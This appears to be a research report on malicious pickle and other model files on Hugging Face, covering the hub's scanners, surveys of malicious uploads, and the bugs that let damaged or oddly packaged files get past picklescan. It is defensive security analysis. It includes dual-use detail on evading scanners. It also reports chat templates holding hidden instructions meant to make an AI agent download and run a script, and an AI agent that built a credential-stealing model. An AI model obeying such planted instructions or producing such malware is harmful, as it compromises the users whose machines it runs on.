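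These numbers are from before the hub had any commercial scanner, and they include every model able to run code, harmless or not. Protect AI attributed most of the 1,347 to the limits of Hugging Face's scanner, which read only pickle files. A few were pickles with imports such as exec, which picklescan should have caught. The post ended by recommending Guardian, the company's commercial scanner.

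In October 2024, Hugging Face adopted Guardian. In *Hugging Face Teams Up with Protect AI*, staff of the two companies, posting as mcpotato and sean-pai, wrote that Guardian would automatically scan any public model repository whenever someone uploaded files to it. They warned that it would take time to catch up on the more than one million repositories already on the hub.

Guardian checks files against a numbered catalogue of threats, most of them specific to one format. One entry covers Lambda layers, which are custom Python code that can be saved inside models built with the Keras library. Another covers archives that could write files to the wrong place on a computer when unpacked. By April 2025 the catalogue also included threats in TensorFlow models and in llamafiles, which package a language model with the program that runs it. Outside researchers contribute to the catalogue through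 a bounty program, and had sent in over 200 reports since October.

For pickles, the company says Guardian also follows execution paths to find dangerous code that an attacker reaches through another library. That would address a gap in picklescan's name-based method.

Guardian flags a model if it can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* defends this policy by arguing that attackers can disguise harmful code as innocuous, so inspecting the code isn't enough to clear it. Visitors to the hub see an alert beside the file, with a link to a report on Protect AI's website that explains the type of threat.

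By April 1, 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Under the policy, any match with the catalogue is an issue, even a harmless Lambda layer, and the average flagged model had nearly seven. The 352,000 issues are therefore not a count of malware, and 51,700 is only an upper limit on the number of malicious models Guardian had found. Protect AI also reported answering 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, in about 8 milliseconds each. Most must have been lookups of existing scan results, because no scanner can read several gigabytes in that time.

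The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI, the maker of Guardian, on July 22, 2025. That October, it finished building the technology into its own security platform, Prisma AIRS. Hugging Face's documentation still listed Protect AI in July 2026.

### JFrog's scanner and the 96% figure

JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software, joined the hub on March 4, 2025. Its scanner reads PyTorch files, pickles and several related formats, along with TensorFlow, Keras and GGUF models, and it also checks configuration files. Unlike Guardian, it is meant to flag only malicious code.

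To judge that, it has to make the code readable. A pickle holds opcodes, and a Lambda layer holds bytecode, the compact form into which Python translates a program before running it. Decompiling turns either of them back into ordinary lines of Python. In *JFrog and Hugging Face Join Forces to Expose Malicious ML Models*, JFrog (2025) describes four steps:

1. Find out whether the file contains code.
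2. Extract the code and decompile it.
3. Rewrite the result in a standard form, so that the scanner can examine each operation in context.
4. Dismiss the alarm if the code turns out to be harmless.

JFrog's main example is a test file whose name describes the model as benign and any detection as a false positive. The hub marked it "unsafe" because it imports getattr. The decompiled code has more than 8,600 lines, and the line that triggered the warning uses getattr to fetch the function that runs a YOLO model's detection layer. Decompiling exposes the call's arguments, which picklescan ignores, so JFrog's scanner can recognize this use as harmless.

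JFrog's method probably still begins with a list of function names, since its published evidence against two dangerous models is tagged "dangerous_imports". If so, the later steps might never examine a function that is missing from the list.

JFrog says that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on Hugging Face. The figure comes from the company's own analysis of all the models that the hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning. JFrog judged more than 96% of those models harmless, but that percentage doesn't measure how many of the false alarms its scanner eliminates.

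Suppose the hub had flagged 1,000 models and 960 of them were harmless. A scanner that removed 96% of the false alarms would clear 922 models, leaving 38 false alarms and the 40 real threats. If JFrog used its own scanner's results to decide which models were harmless, the scanner would necessarily have removed all 960. Neither the share of flagged models that were harmless nor the share of false alarms removed is the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models that get flagged. That rate could be quite low even if nearly every alarm were false.

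The first claim is believable, since Qin and colleagues treated all 21 of the "unsafe" files in their sample of popular repositories as harmless. Confirming the second claim would require an outside test on files that had been classified without JFrog's scanner.

In a press release on the same day, JFrog (2025) added that, again by its own evaluation, it had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified. It also promised a "JFrog Certified" checkmark for models that are safer to use. Visitors can read JFrog's explanation of a threat even when the scanner has classified it as a false alarm, but they can see the decompiled code only through JFrog's platform.

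### ClamAV and VirusTotal

Hugging Face used ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, for a few years before it was much help with models. In March 2025, Hugging Face still wrote in its documentation that ClamAV catches many dangerous files but "doesn't cover pickle exploits".

That changed on August 5, 2025, when Cisco (2025), whose researchers maintain ClamAV, announced a partnership with Hugging Face to scan every public file on the hub. Antivirus programs mostly work by comparing files with signatures, which are descriptions of known malware. Cisco released new signatures for dangerous code in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. A new version, ClamAV 1.5, also recognizes model files, so it can apply rules written for them. According to Cisco, the check takes milliseconds. Visitors see a badge marking the file "ok" or "infected".

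ClamAV's main contribution is probably its breadth. It scans every file in a repository, including scripts and documents, which could contain ordinary malware unrelated to the model.

On October 22, 2025, the hub's file pages began showing results from VirusTotal, which collects verdicts on suspicious files from many antivirus engines. The announcement, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025), states that VirusTotal continuously scans all of the hub's more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. Further down, however, it describes only a lookup. When someone opens a page on the hub, Hugging Face checks VirusTotal's database for each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If VirusTotal has analyzed an identical file before, the page shows whether it was clean or malicious and links to the full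 report.

This protects users' privacy because Hugging Face sends no file contents to VirusTotal. But changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so a new or slightly altered malicious model won't match anything in the database until someone submits that exact file. The lookup is therefore most useful against malware that attackers have already spread elsewhere.

For pickle attacks, VirusTotal may have added very little at first. Cisco had said in August that ClamAV was the only antivirus engine on VirusTotal that detected malicious models. If that was still true in October, a match for a malicious pickle mostly repeated the result of a scanner that Hugging Face was already running. VirusTotal (2025) said that it was adding support for specialized tools, including ModelScan and picklescan, but Hugging Face was already running picklescan too.

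### When scanners disagree

The scanners often give different verdicts on the same file, and the hub shows the most severe one as the file's label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* documents this in a test where researchers in Milan uploaded attack demonstrations to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. The attacks used flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a secure way to share scikit-learn models. The developers have since fixed those flaws. The researchers also uploaded simpler models for comparison, some harmless and some malicious. The table gives five results.

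| File | Picklescan | ClamAV | Guardian | JFrog | Hub's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras model that exploits a flaw in how Keras finds modules | not a pickle | no issue | unsafe | no issue | unsafe |
| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | unsafe | unsafe |
| Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer | not a pickle | no issue | suspicious | unsafe | unsafe |
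| Malicious pickle with the extension .skops | not a pickle | no issue | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Skops model that exploits a flaw in Skops | not a pickle | no issue | no issue | not a model | safe |

The first two rows are the best argument for using several scanners. Guardian alone caught one attack and JFrog alone caught the other, so if either had been missing, the hub would have labelled a malicious model "safe". Guardian caught its attack because a researcher had reported the Keras flaw to Protect AI's bounty program. The company says it was warning Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public.

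The third row is a false positive. JFrog reported malicious code in the model's Lambda layer, but the layer did nothing. Six months earlier, JFrog had criticized other scanners for the same kind of mistake, flagging Lambda layers without looking inside them. It had counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on the hub, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

Because the hub shows the most severe label, an additional scanner can turn a "safe" label into a warning but cannot remove a warning. JFrog advertises that its scanner reduces false positives, but it cannot do so in the hub's label. If picklescan marks a harmless YOLO model "unsafe" and JFrog clears it, the label remains "unsafe". JFrog's verdict helps only visitors who open the individual results and decide which scanner to believe.

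An alert from Guardian means that the model can run code, while one from JFrog is supposed to mean that the code is harmful. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers to expect its results to differ from Hugging Face's, because Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

Sometimes one scanner returns no result. When the Milan researchers uploaded another of their Keras attacks, JFrog's analysis stayed in the queue indefinitely, and the same thing happened when they uploaded the file again. Guardian had already marked the file "suspicious", but the hub showed no overall label.

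The hub's labels only warn users, but Protect AI, JFrog and Cisco all sell products that block dangerous models before they reach a company's computers. The free results on Hugging Face also advertise those products, which is a reason to treat the companies' statistics with some caution.

### Do the scanners miss the same files?

An extra scanner helps if it catches malicious models that the others miss. Suppose two scanners each miss 20 out of 100 malicious models. Both will miss only about 4 if their failures are independent, but they will miss the same 20 if they have the same weaknesses, in which case the second scanner adds nothing. However, independent mistakes produce more false alarms than shared ones. If each scanner flags 10% of harmless files, a hub that shows the most severe label will flag 19% of them when the scanners' mistakes are independent, compared with 10% when the mistakes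 are the same.

Real scanners fall somewhere in between. The Keras results show some independence, and so does a case JFrog describes, in which the hub had labelled a pickle "safe". The file imported a little-known function from Hugging Face's own transformers library that the other scanners did not flag as dangerous. When someone loaded the model, the function would download and load a second, malicious model. JFrog's scanner flagged the import. The case shows a real gap in the lists, but JFrog chose the example and would be unlikely to publish one that its own scanner missed.

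Scanners commonly have trouble with unfamiliar formats. None of the four scanners could analyze Skops files, so the hub labeled both Skops attacks in the Milan test "safe". Guardian reported "no issue", the same result it gives for a file it has examined and found harmless. JFrog's result, "not a model", was more accurate, but the hub still applied the "safe" label. The label therefore didn't distinguish between files in which scanners found no problem and files they couldn't analyze, which is harder to excuse for a format that Hugging Face itself promotes as secure.

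Malicious pickles also sometimes get past all of the scanners. In September 2025, when Guardian, JFrog and the improved ClamAV were all in place, Trail of Bits reported that it had uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository on Hugging Face and that no scanner had detected it. The firm was introducing its own scanner, but anyone with the file could easily repeat the test.

The scanners most likely share failures because they use similar methods. Qin and colleagues found that picklescan, ModelScan and Trail of Bits's Fickling all failed to analyze the same set of unusually packaged files. All three tools also rely mainly on the names of imports. Guardian and JFrog do more than check import names, but a file that a scanner can't unpack can evade a sophisticated analysis as easily as a crude one.

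### Other hubs

Of the five hubs that the Milan researchers compared, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. PyTorch Hub doesn't host models itself. Its maintainers approve additions to an official list, but the command that fetches listed models can also fetch a model from any public GitHub repository.

The comparison relied on what the hubs publish, so it could have missed hubs that scan files without announcing it. It also left out two Chinese hubs, ModelScope and OpenCSG, so it doesn't establish that Hugging Face is the only hub that scans files.

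A hub has little financial excuse for not scanning, because Picklescan and ModelScan are free and Cisco has made ClamAV's model detection available to all ClamAV users. A hub that adopted all three would lack Guardian's catalogue and JFrog's decompiler, but it would catch the most common kind of malicious pickle, which openly imports a function for running commands.

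## What malicious models were found on Hugging Face in 2024 and 2025?

Outside researchers ran several large searches of Hugging Face in 2024 and 2025. The largest academic search found 91 malicious models among about 706,000. Many of the malicious models found in these searches were tests or demonstrations, but some would have given a stranger control of any computer that loaded them. No public report identifies a person or company harmed by a pickle model from the hub.

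### JFrog's hundred models

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with harmful payloads, meaning code that an attacker hides in a file. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* covered the finding on February 28, 2024. JFrog was then scanning Hugging Face from outside, a year before it became one of the hub's scanning partners. Its system checked every new upload several times a day and focused on PyTorch and Keras models, because they were popular and ways of hiding code in them were publicly known. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models were built with PyTorch and the rest with Keras. JFrog didn't publish the number of models it examined, so its count doesn't show what share were malicious.

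JFrog wrote that it had excluded false positives and counted only "real, harmful payloads", but later in the same post it described most "malicious" payloads as attempts by researchers and bounty hunters to get code to run. One such payload opened the calculator on a Mac. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and JFrog did not say how many of the 100 models could have done damage.

JFrog gave the most attention to goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user called baller423. Loading the file started a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and runs whatever commands the attacker types. The code had one version for Windows and another for other systems. Goober2 was gone from the hub by the time JFrog published its report, but another user, star23, had uploaded models with the same code and different addresses to connect to. Hugging Face blocked one of these,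 baller8, after several users reported it.

Hugging Face's scanner had probably flagged most of these files already. Academic researchers later found that the hub had flagged one model containing the same code because it imported exec. But the hub gives the same warning when a file uses exec harmlessly. JFrog went further by extracting the code and showing where it connected. JFrog also found that the scanner didn't flag one function that can run code. Its researchers uploaded a test model that used this function, under the account name MustEr, and the model's page showed no warning.

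### Was goober2 an attack?

The best evidence that goober2 was an attack is its code, which was complete and pointed to a real address on the public internet. Someone who only wanted to prove that a model can run code could have made it open a calculator. JFrog argued that researchers don't publish working exploits, so the uploader broke a basic rule of the field even if they meant no harm.

Other evidence suggests this was an experiment. The address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes. The page for one of star23's models had a warning not to download it. JFrog also set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with fake passwords and common data science tools, and let it connect to the attacker's server. It stayed connected for a day but received no commands.

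None of this is conclusive. Either a student in South Korea or a criminal who had broken into a university computer might have uploaded goober2. The attacker might have recognized the honeypot or not been watching. The warning on star23's page is better evidence, since a thief has little reason to tell visitors to stay away. However, star23's connection to baller423 is inferred from the shared code and similar model names.

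The goober2 model seems most likely to have been a careless experiment. It was still dangerous, because anyone who loaded it would have given whoever controlled the server access to their computer. It therefore belongs in a count of dangerous files, but it is weak evidence that criminals were targeting users of the hub.

### Two academic searches

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger search, conducted with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The search system, MalHug, ran for over three months on Ant Group's copy of the hub and covered 705,991 model repositories and 176,386 datasets, totaling 179.4 terabytes.

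MalHug first checked each pickle file for opcodes and imports that could run code. If it found any, it decompiled the file and traced how data moved through the program. For example, a program that reads the user's login name and passes it to a network connection is probably stealing it. MalHug also compared the code with patterns from known malicious commands, and researchers reviewed the results by hand.

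The study reported 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. That is about one in 7,800 repositories, or one in 6,300 excluding repositories that contained no model. The malicious models and dataset scripts it found dated from March 2022 to June 2024.

The 91 models appear to include harmless demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues sorted the models by behavior, and "proof-of-concept" is one of the main categories, along with remote control and information theft. They illustrate their decompiler with a model from MustEr, the account that JFrog's researchers had used for a test. If they counted that model, their total includes JFrog's own research.

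The most common risky import was getattr, which picklescan reports in harmless YOLO models. MalHug found it 3,775 times in models, and none of the uses the researchers inspected was malicious. The other risky pickle functions they list, such as exec and eval, appeared 78 times in total. That is close to the number of malicious pickle models, so the researchers probably classed nearly every model that openly imported one of these functions as malicious.

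MalHug's clearest case of theft was in a dataset rather than a model. Some datasets came with a loading script, a Python program that Hugging Face's dataset library ran by default, and nine of these scripts were malicious. One stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. Another collected details of the computer and its running programs. Hugging Face was already planning to require the user's permission before running such scripts. Zhao and colleagues published the malicious files for other researchers to study but don't report whether Hugging Face removed them.

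Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, took a different approach and actually loaded the models. Their tool, later known as ModelTracer, opened each one inside an isolated container and recorded the Python functions it called and its requests to the operating system. The researchers then looked for signs such as network connections and newly started programs. Of 12,973 models, the tool flagged 86. In 72 of these, the computer had only opened a connection to itself and closed it again. The researchers judged the other 14 malicious:

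- Nine opened a reverse shell, all with the same code but with different addresses.
- Three opened a web browser and printed a message.
- One listed the files in a folder.
- One printed "pwnd!", hacker slang for having taken over a computer.

Two of the browser files contained the comment "just to be extra sneaky, let's clean up", which Casey and colleagues took as a sign that the uploader was practicing. So only the nine reverse shells were a serious danger, and their code matches goober2's. The hub had already marked one of these nine for importing exec.

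The researchers also examined a random sample of 383 models by hand and found no malicious ones that the tool had missed. The sample was too small to rule out a low rate of missed malicious models. If one model in a thousand were malicious, about two in three samples of that size would contain none.

Casey and colleagues found about one malicious model in 930, roughly eight times MalHug's rate. They don't explain how they chose the 12,973 models, so their rate isn't a reliable estimate for the whole hub. The totals can't be added together because JFrog and Casey's team probably counted some of the same files. Zhao and colleagues found ten star23 models with goober2's code. The models connected to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and Zhao and colleagues suspected that the uploader was using proxy servers to hide their location.

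### The 2025 cases

Early in 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged as unsafe, and named them nullifAI. In *Hugging Face*, heise online reports that the model examined looks like a proof of concept.

In May 2025, stronger evidence of criminals using pickle emerged on a different site, PyPI, where most Python programmers get their libraries. ReversingLabs found three new packages there that posed as tools for Alibaba's AI services. Each came with a PyTorch model, which loaded when a user installed and imported the package. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) describes two of the packages and notes that the attacker had disguised the malicious code inside the model.

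The hidden code sent out the user's name, network address and Git settings file, which usually contains an email address. OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025) classifies the campaign's intent as clearly malicious. According to SC Media's *Malicious PyPI packages exploit ML models to deploy infostealer*, the packages had almost 1,600 downloads before PyPI removed them.

A Python package can run code without pickle, so the attacker presumably used a model because security tools for packages were less likely to look inside a model file. The victims never chose to download a model, and Hugging Face's scan labels couldn't have warned them.

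Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million Hugging Face models, four times JFrog's count from early 2024. The hub had grown since then, attackers may have become more active, and JFrog may have become better at finding malicious models.

### Has a pickle model harmed anyone?

JFrog thought the users who reported baller8 had been victims of it, but they could also have learned about the payload from the hub's warning or by examining the file. JFrog doesn't describe any theft or damage.

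The PyPI packages are the most likely case of a pickle causing real harm. The theft was automatic, so anyone who imported one of the packages on an internet-connected computer probably lost some information. Some of the 1,600 downloads may have come from automated systems, and none of the reports names a victim.

Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 supposedly malicious models to evaluate their restricted loader. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later loaded all of them to test how much harm they do. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names such as YOUAREHACKED.txt. Three others ran without doing anything malicious, and four failed because of mistakes or missing files. One had no malicious payload, which *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) confirms.

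Of the 84 models in the collection, 28 were therefore harmless in practice. Another four called Windows functions, so they couldn't run on the Linux test machines. Ali and Case's system classed the behavior of the remaining 52 as malicious, but some of these may also have been demonstrations, because the system can treat starting another program as an attack.

No victims are known, but there may have been some. A reverse shell shows no message on the screen, and a company that later finds an intruder may never trace the break-in to a model that an engineer loaded months earlier. Hugging Face counts downloads, but it can't tell whether anyone opened the file or whether their loader blocked it.

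### Why the counts differ

Published figures for dangerous models range from a few dozen to more than half of the files examined. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers counted files in an unsafe format, models able to run code, or models that did something malicious.

| What the researchers counted | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model files in a format the authors consider unsafe | Casey and colleagues | 13,466 of 22,834 (59%) |
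| Files into which the authors could insert their own code | Casey and colleagues | 10,096 of 10,528 (96%) |
| Models that used functions able to run arbitrary code | Protect AI | 3,354 of more than 400,000 (under 1%) |
| Models classed as malicious | Zhao and colleagues | 91 of 705,991 (0.013%) |

The 96% figure comes from an experiment in which Casey and colleagues took ordinary models, added code that wrote the word "HACKED" to a file, and checked whether the code ran. An attacker could do the same to almost any pickle, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone had tampered with the models on the hub.

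About 1,900 of the modified files also did not run the code on loading. These were in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The researchers put their code in a text field that describes the model and then ran it with a separate command. A real attacker would have to persuade the victim to run that command.

The two academic teams disagree about which formats are unsafe. Casey and colleagues include ONNX and NumPy's array format, while Zhao and colleagues class both as secure. This affects the criticism of Hugging Face, because Casey and colleagues report that the hub's scanner missed 8,329 files, by which they mean unflagged files in formats they consider unsafe. More than half were ONNX, NumPy or Keras-type files, which a pickle scanner isn't designed to check.

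Estimates of how many models are actually malicious are much closer together, ranging from one in 930 to one in 7,800. They still depend on whether a file that prints "pwnd!" counts as an attack. Guardian's figure of 51,700 flagged models belongs with the counts of models that can run code.

### What researchers found in 2026

Ali and Case also searched 105,000 models added to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, along with 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. Their system loaded each model, gave it sample input if necessary, and checked for 195 patterns of malicious behavior. The search covered 36 file formats, including pickle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the uploads examined there.

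Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was a reverse shell disguised as a version of Qwen2, a popular Chinese language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, it appeared on March 27. The researchers found it three days later, when it had 108 downloads, and it was removed after they reported it.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes the other repository, whose pickle files gathered information about the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had itself marked the repository unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on May 5. Its name, test-lora-weights, leaves some doubt about whether the uploader was targeting real victims.

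A case two days later had a far higher download count and involved no pickle file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and copied its description almost exactly. The repository included a Python program that, when run, downloaded password-stealing malware to Windows computers. It was among the hub's top trending repositories and had over 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer cautioned that the attacker may have inflated the download count, and most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automated.

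The November campaign JFrog discovered relied mainly on custom Python files, but it also used pickle. ThreatRoundup explains that the first model, a fake version of Llama, contained the same credential-stealing code in two pickle files. PyTorch's weights-only mode would have blocked both. An AI agent built the model. Fourteen seconds after uploading it, the agent tested it on its own machine and published its own passwords and keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a model with no weights at all, and the hub gave no warning. JFrog found no sign of any other victim. Its report covers a single campaign, so it doesn't show how common such files are.

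Düzgün's scan that month for the security project Malspark included all of the hub's public model repositories, but it looked for only two kinds of attack, hidden instructions in chat templates (the small programs that format each prompt) and extra data after the weights in GGUF files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan covered 572,184 templates. Neither check would detect a malicious pickle, so the five malicious models are not a total for the hub.

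Düzgün acknowledges that the 2,428 downloads aren't a count of victims, although the headline suggests otherwise. The two models that contained the Windows trojan accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. The attacker added the instructions for printing the unpacking command only on November 26, the day before Düzgün took the download figures. The other three models tried to make an AI agent download and run a script, which worked only if the user had given the agent access to the command line. The hub's antivirus and pickle scanners had raised no alert, and all five models were still online on November 27.

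Attackers have also used Hugging Face without putting malicious code in a model. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator distributed malware from the hub and stored stolen data in private datasets there. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that pages on Hugging Face and GitHub were directing players to password-stealing malware.

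Safer loading of pickle files gives attackers a reason to look for other methods, and researchers have found some that require little action from the victim. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes flaws in Hugging Face's library for image models that let a repository's Python files run without the user's permission. Hugging Face fixed them in May.

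These finds show that attackers are using more methods, but not that they are abandoning pickle. Picklescan, which reads only pickle data, flagged 56% of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models, so at least 23 contained a pickle. The 2024 searches concentrated on pickle and Keras files, while Düzgün's looked at templates and GGUF files, so differences between their results mostly reflect what each team was looking for. Measuring a shift in methods would require running the same search, across all file types, on uploads from several years.

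## How did broken and oddly compressed pickles get past the scanner?

Picklescan checks a file's imports against a denylist, but it misses a dangerous import if it can't unpack the file or stops before reaching that import. Two malicious models on Hugging Face drew attention to this weakness in early 2025. Researchers have since reported several other kinds of file that PyTorch or Python would load but picklescan couldn't read properly.

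### The nullifAI models

The two nullifAI models that ReversingLabs reported on January 20, 2025 were in separate repositories, one called ballr7 and the other named with a long row of zeros. Both contained a reverse shell that adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed address. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, and ReversingLabs published its account in February.

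Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer whom CyberScoop quotes, thought the models looked more like a test of a new method than an attack in progress. Neither imitated a popular model or misspelled a popular name, so few people would have downloaded them by mistake. The name ballr7 resembles baller8, one of the models that contained goober2's code a year earlier. The same person may have uploaded both, or someone may have copied the idea, but ReversingLabs doesn't mention a connection.

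The uploader had compressed the files with 7z instead of ZIP, the archive format PyTorch uses, and the pickles inside were damaged. The compression affects how a program unpacks a file, while the damage has no effect until the program reads the opcodes.

### The 7z archive

ReversingLabs thinks picklescan probably didn't flag the models because they were compressed with 7z. If so, picklescan never reached the pickles, and the damage inside them didn't affect the hub's scan result.

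But PyTorch's default loading function can't open 7z archives either. Loading the models in the usual way would have produced an error without running the reverse shell. To run it, the victim would have had to unpack the archive and load the pickle inside. This made it a rather poor attack, which fits Zanki's view that the uploader was experimenting.

Picklescan added support for 7z files in version 0.0.20, according to the changelog that Safety reproduces. The next version came out on February 26, 2025, so this change came within about five weeks of the report. The change lets picklescan open files that PyTorch's default loader rejects, which is useful because some people unpack archives by hand.

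### The damaged pickle

In both models, the malicious code came at the beginning of the pickle, and the list of opcodes ended in an error shortly afterwards. To test whether such damage alone could defeat a scanner, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle that writes a short text to a new file when loaded, and a second version with one extra byte near the end that made it invalid. It scanned and loaded both.

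| Test file | Picklescan's result | What happened on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pickle | Warning about a dangerous import | Python wrote the text file |
| Damaged pickle | Error, with no dangerous import reported | Python wrote the text file, then stopped with an error |

Python ran a broken pickle's instructions in order until it reached the damage. According to ReversingLabs, Picklescan first checked that the whole file was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it was, so an error in the last few bytes kept it from reporting a dangerous import near the start.

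The two test files differed by a single byte and neither was in a 7z archive, so the damage must have caused the difference in picklescan's results. The test doesn't show that damage was the reason the two models on the hub went undetected. ReversingLabs also doesn't report testing the damaged file with Guardian, which was already in use on the hub and apparently hadn't flagged the models either.

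The error on loading is only a small drawback for an attacker. A victim who sees it will probably assume the download was incomplete and try again, which runs the code a second time.

ReversingLabs says that Hugging Face changed picklescan to identify threats in broken pickle files, but doesn't explain how. The release notes for versions 0.0.20 to 0.0.24 don't mention damaged pickles. The obvious fix would be to report every import found before the error, which would have been enough for the nullifAI models because their malicious code came before the error.

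### Reading a file as PyTorch reads it

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) states the general rule for a scanner: "It must interpret files precisely as PyTorch would." The rule is hard to follow because PyTorch accepts many files that don't conform to the ZIP standard.

The software security company Sonatype found several such differences soon after the nullifAI report. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* lists four flaws, all discovered by its engineer Trevor Madge. One was a missing denylist entry. The other three concerned the way picklescan unpacked PyTorch files:

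- Picklescan decided which files in an archive were pickles by looking at their extensions, while PyTorch would also load a pickle with an unusual extension. GCVE's *CVE-2025-1889* notes that such a file would pass the check and appear safe.
- A ZIP archive records each file's name twice, once beside the file and once in a directory. Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1944* explains that Python's ZIP library refuses to open a file if the two names differ, which made picklescan crash. PyTorch ignores the difference.
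- ZIP archives also contain settings called flags, and some combinations made Python's library raise an error even though PyTorch could still load the model.

Picklescan's maintainers fixed all four between February 26 and March 9, 2025. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-1945*, they dealt with the flags by replacing Python's ZIP reader with a more tolerant one of their own.

The new reader was still stricter than PyTorch. On June 29, 2025, JFrog reported three more flaws. One was another gap in how names were matched against the denylist, and the other two again arose because the scanner and PyTorch read files differently.

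The flaw CVE-2025-10155 arose because picklescan checked a file's extension first, while PyTorch goes by the contents. If someone gave an ordinary pickle a PyTorch extension, picklescan returned an error, but PyTorch loaded the file.

CVE-2025-10156 arose because picklescan stopped scanning if a checksum in the archive was wrong. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents so that software can detect accidental corruption. PyTorch's developers switch checksum verification off when they build the library, so PyTorch loaded the model anyway. GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025) traces the fault to picklescan's tolerant ZIP reader, which had solved the problem with flags in March. The fix that Corgea reproduces makes the reader skip the checksum too.

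| Flaw | What picklescan and PyTorch treated differently | Result of the scan | First version with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | Pickles with unusual extensions inside an archive | Finished without reading the hidden pickle | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1944 | File names that don't match | Error | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Flags in the archive | Error | 0.0.23 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | Misleading file extensions | Error | 0.0.31 |
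| CVE-2025-10156 | Wrong checksums | Error | 0.0.31 |

JFrog dates the fixes in version 0.0.31 to September 2, 2025, a little over two months after its report, while piwheels lists the release under September 8. In an article published on December 2, JFrog called the flaws "zero-days", a term that normally means flaws that have no fix yet. By then the fix was three months old and the public vulnerability records, with links to demonstrations, had been online since September 17, so the article was useful mainly as a reminder to update.

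The severity scores for these flaws don't help much in comparing them. Sonatype rated the mismatched names 5.3 out of 10, or medium. JFrog rated both of its file-reading flaws 9.3, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database, using an older version of the scoring system, gave 7.8 to the misleading extension and 9.8 to the wrong checksum. In each case, an attacker can get a malicious file past the scanner, but somebody still has to load it. That seems inconsistent with the 9.8 score, which is based on the victim doing nothing.

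There is little sign that attackers used any of these flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted only proof-of-concept demonstrations when it assessed two of the records, the one for wrong checksums and GCVE's *PickleScan Security Bypass Using Misleading File Extension* (2025). Companies or researchers who were looking for weaknesses found all of the flaws.

The problem has kept returning. In August 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) described a parsing mistake that affected picklescan, ModelScan and the scanners on Hugging Face's site. In February 2026, picklescan 1.0.3 fixed another flaw, which GitLab rates as medium severity, in how it recognized a marker in PyTorch files. Each fix brings picklescan's parsing a little closer to PyTorch's, but the maintainers have to discover the details of how PyTorch reads files one at a time, and PyTorch's developers can change them.

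### PickleFuzzer

Differences also arise after a scanner has found and unpacked the right pickle, because Python's own programs read some pickles differently. Python has no official specification of the pickle format. Its standard release includes two loaders, one written in Python and a faster one written in C, which Python normally uses. It also includes pickletools, which picklescan and several other scanners use to list a pickle's opcodes. If pickletools rejects a file that the loaders accept, the scan fails but the model still loads.

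Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, searched for such disagreements automatically. Their tool is a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of random inputs. Since there was no specification to work from, they studied the three programs and wrote down rules for making valid pickles. PickleFuzzer then repeats three steps:

1. It makes a random pickle, by default with up to 20 opcodes before the final STOP, and picks random settings, such as the text encoding.
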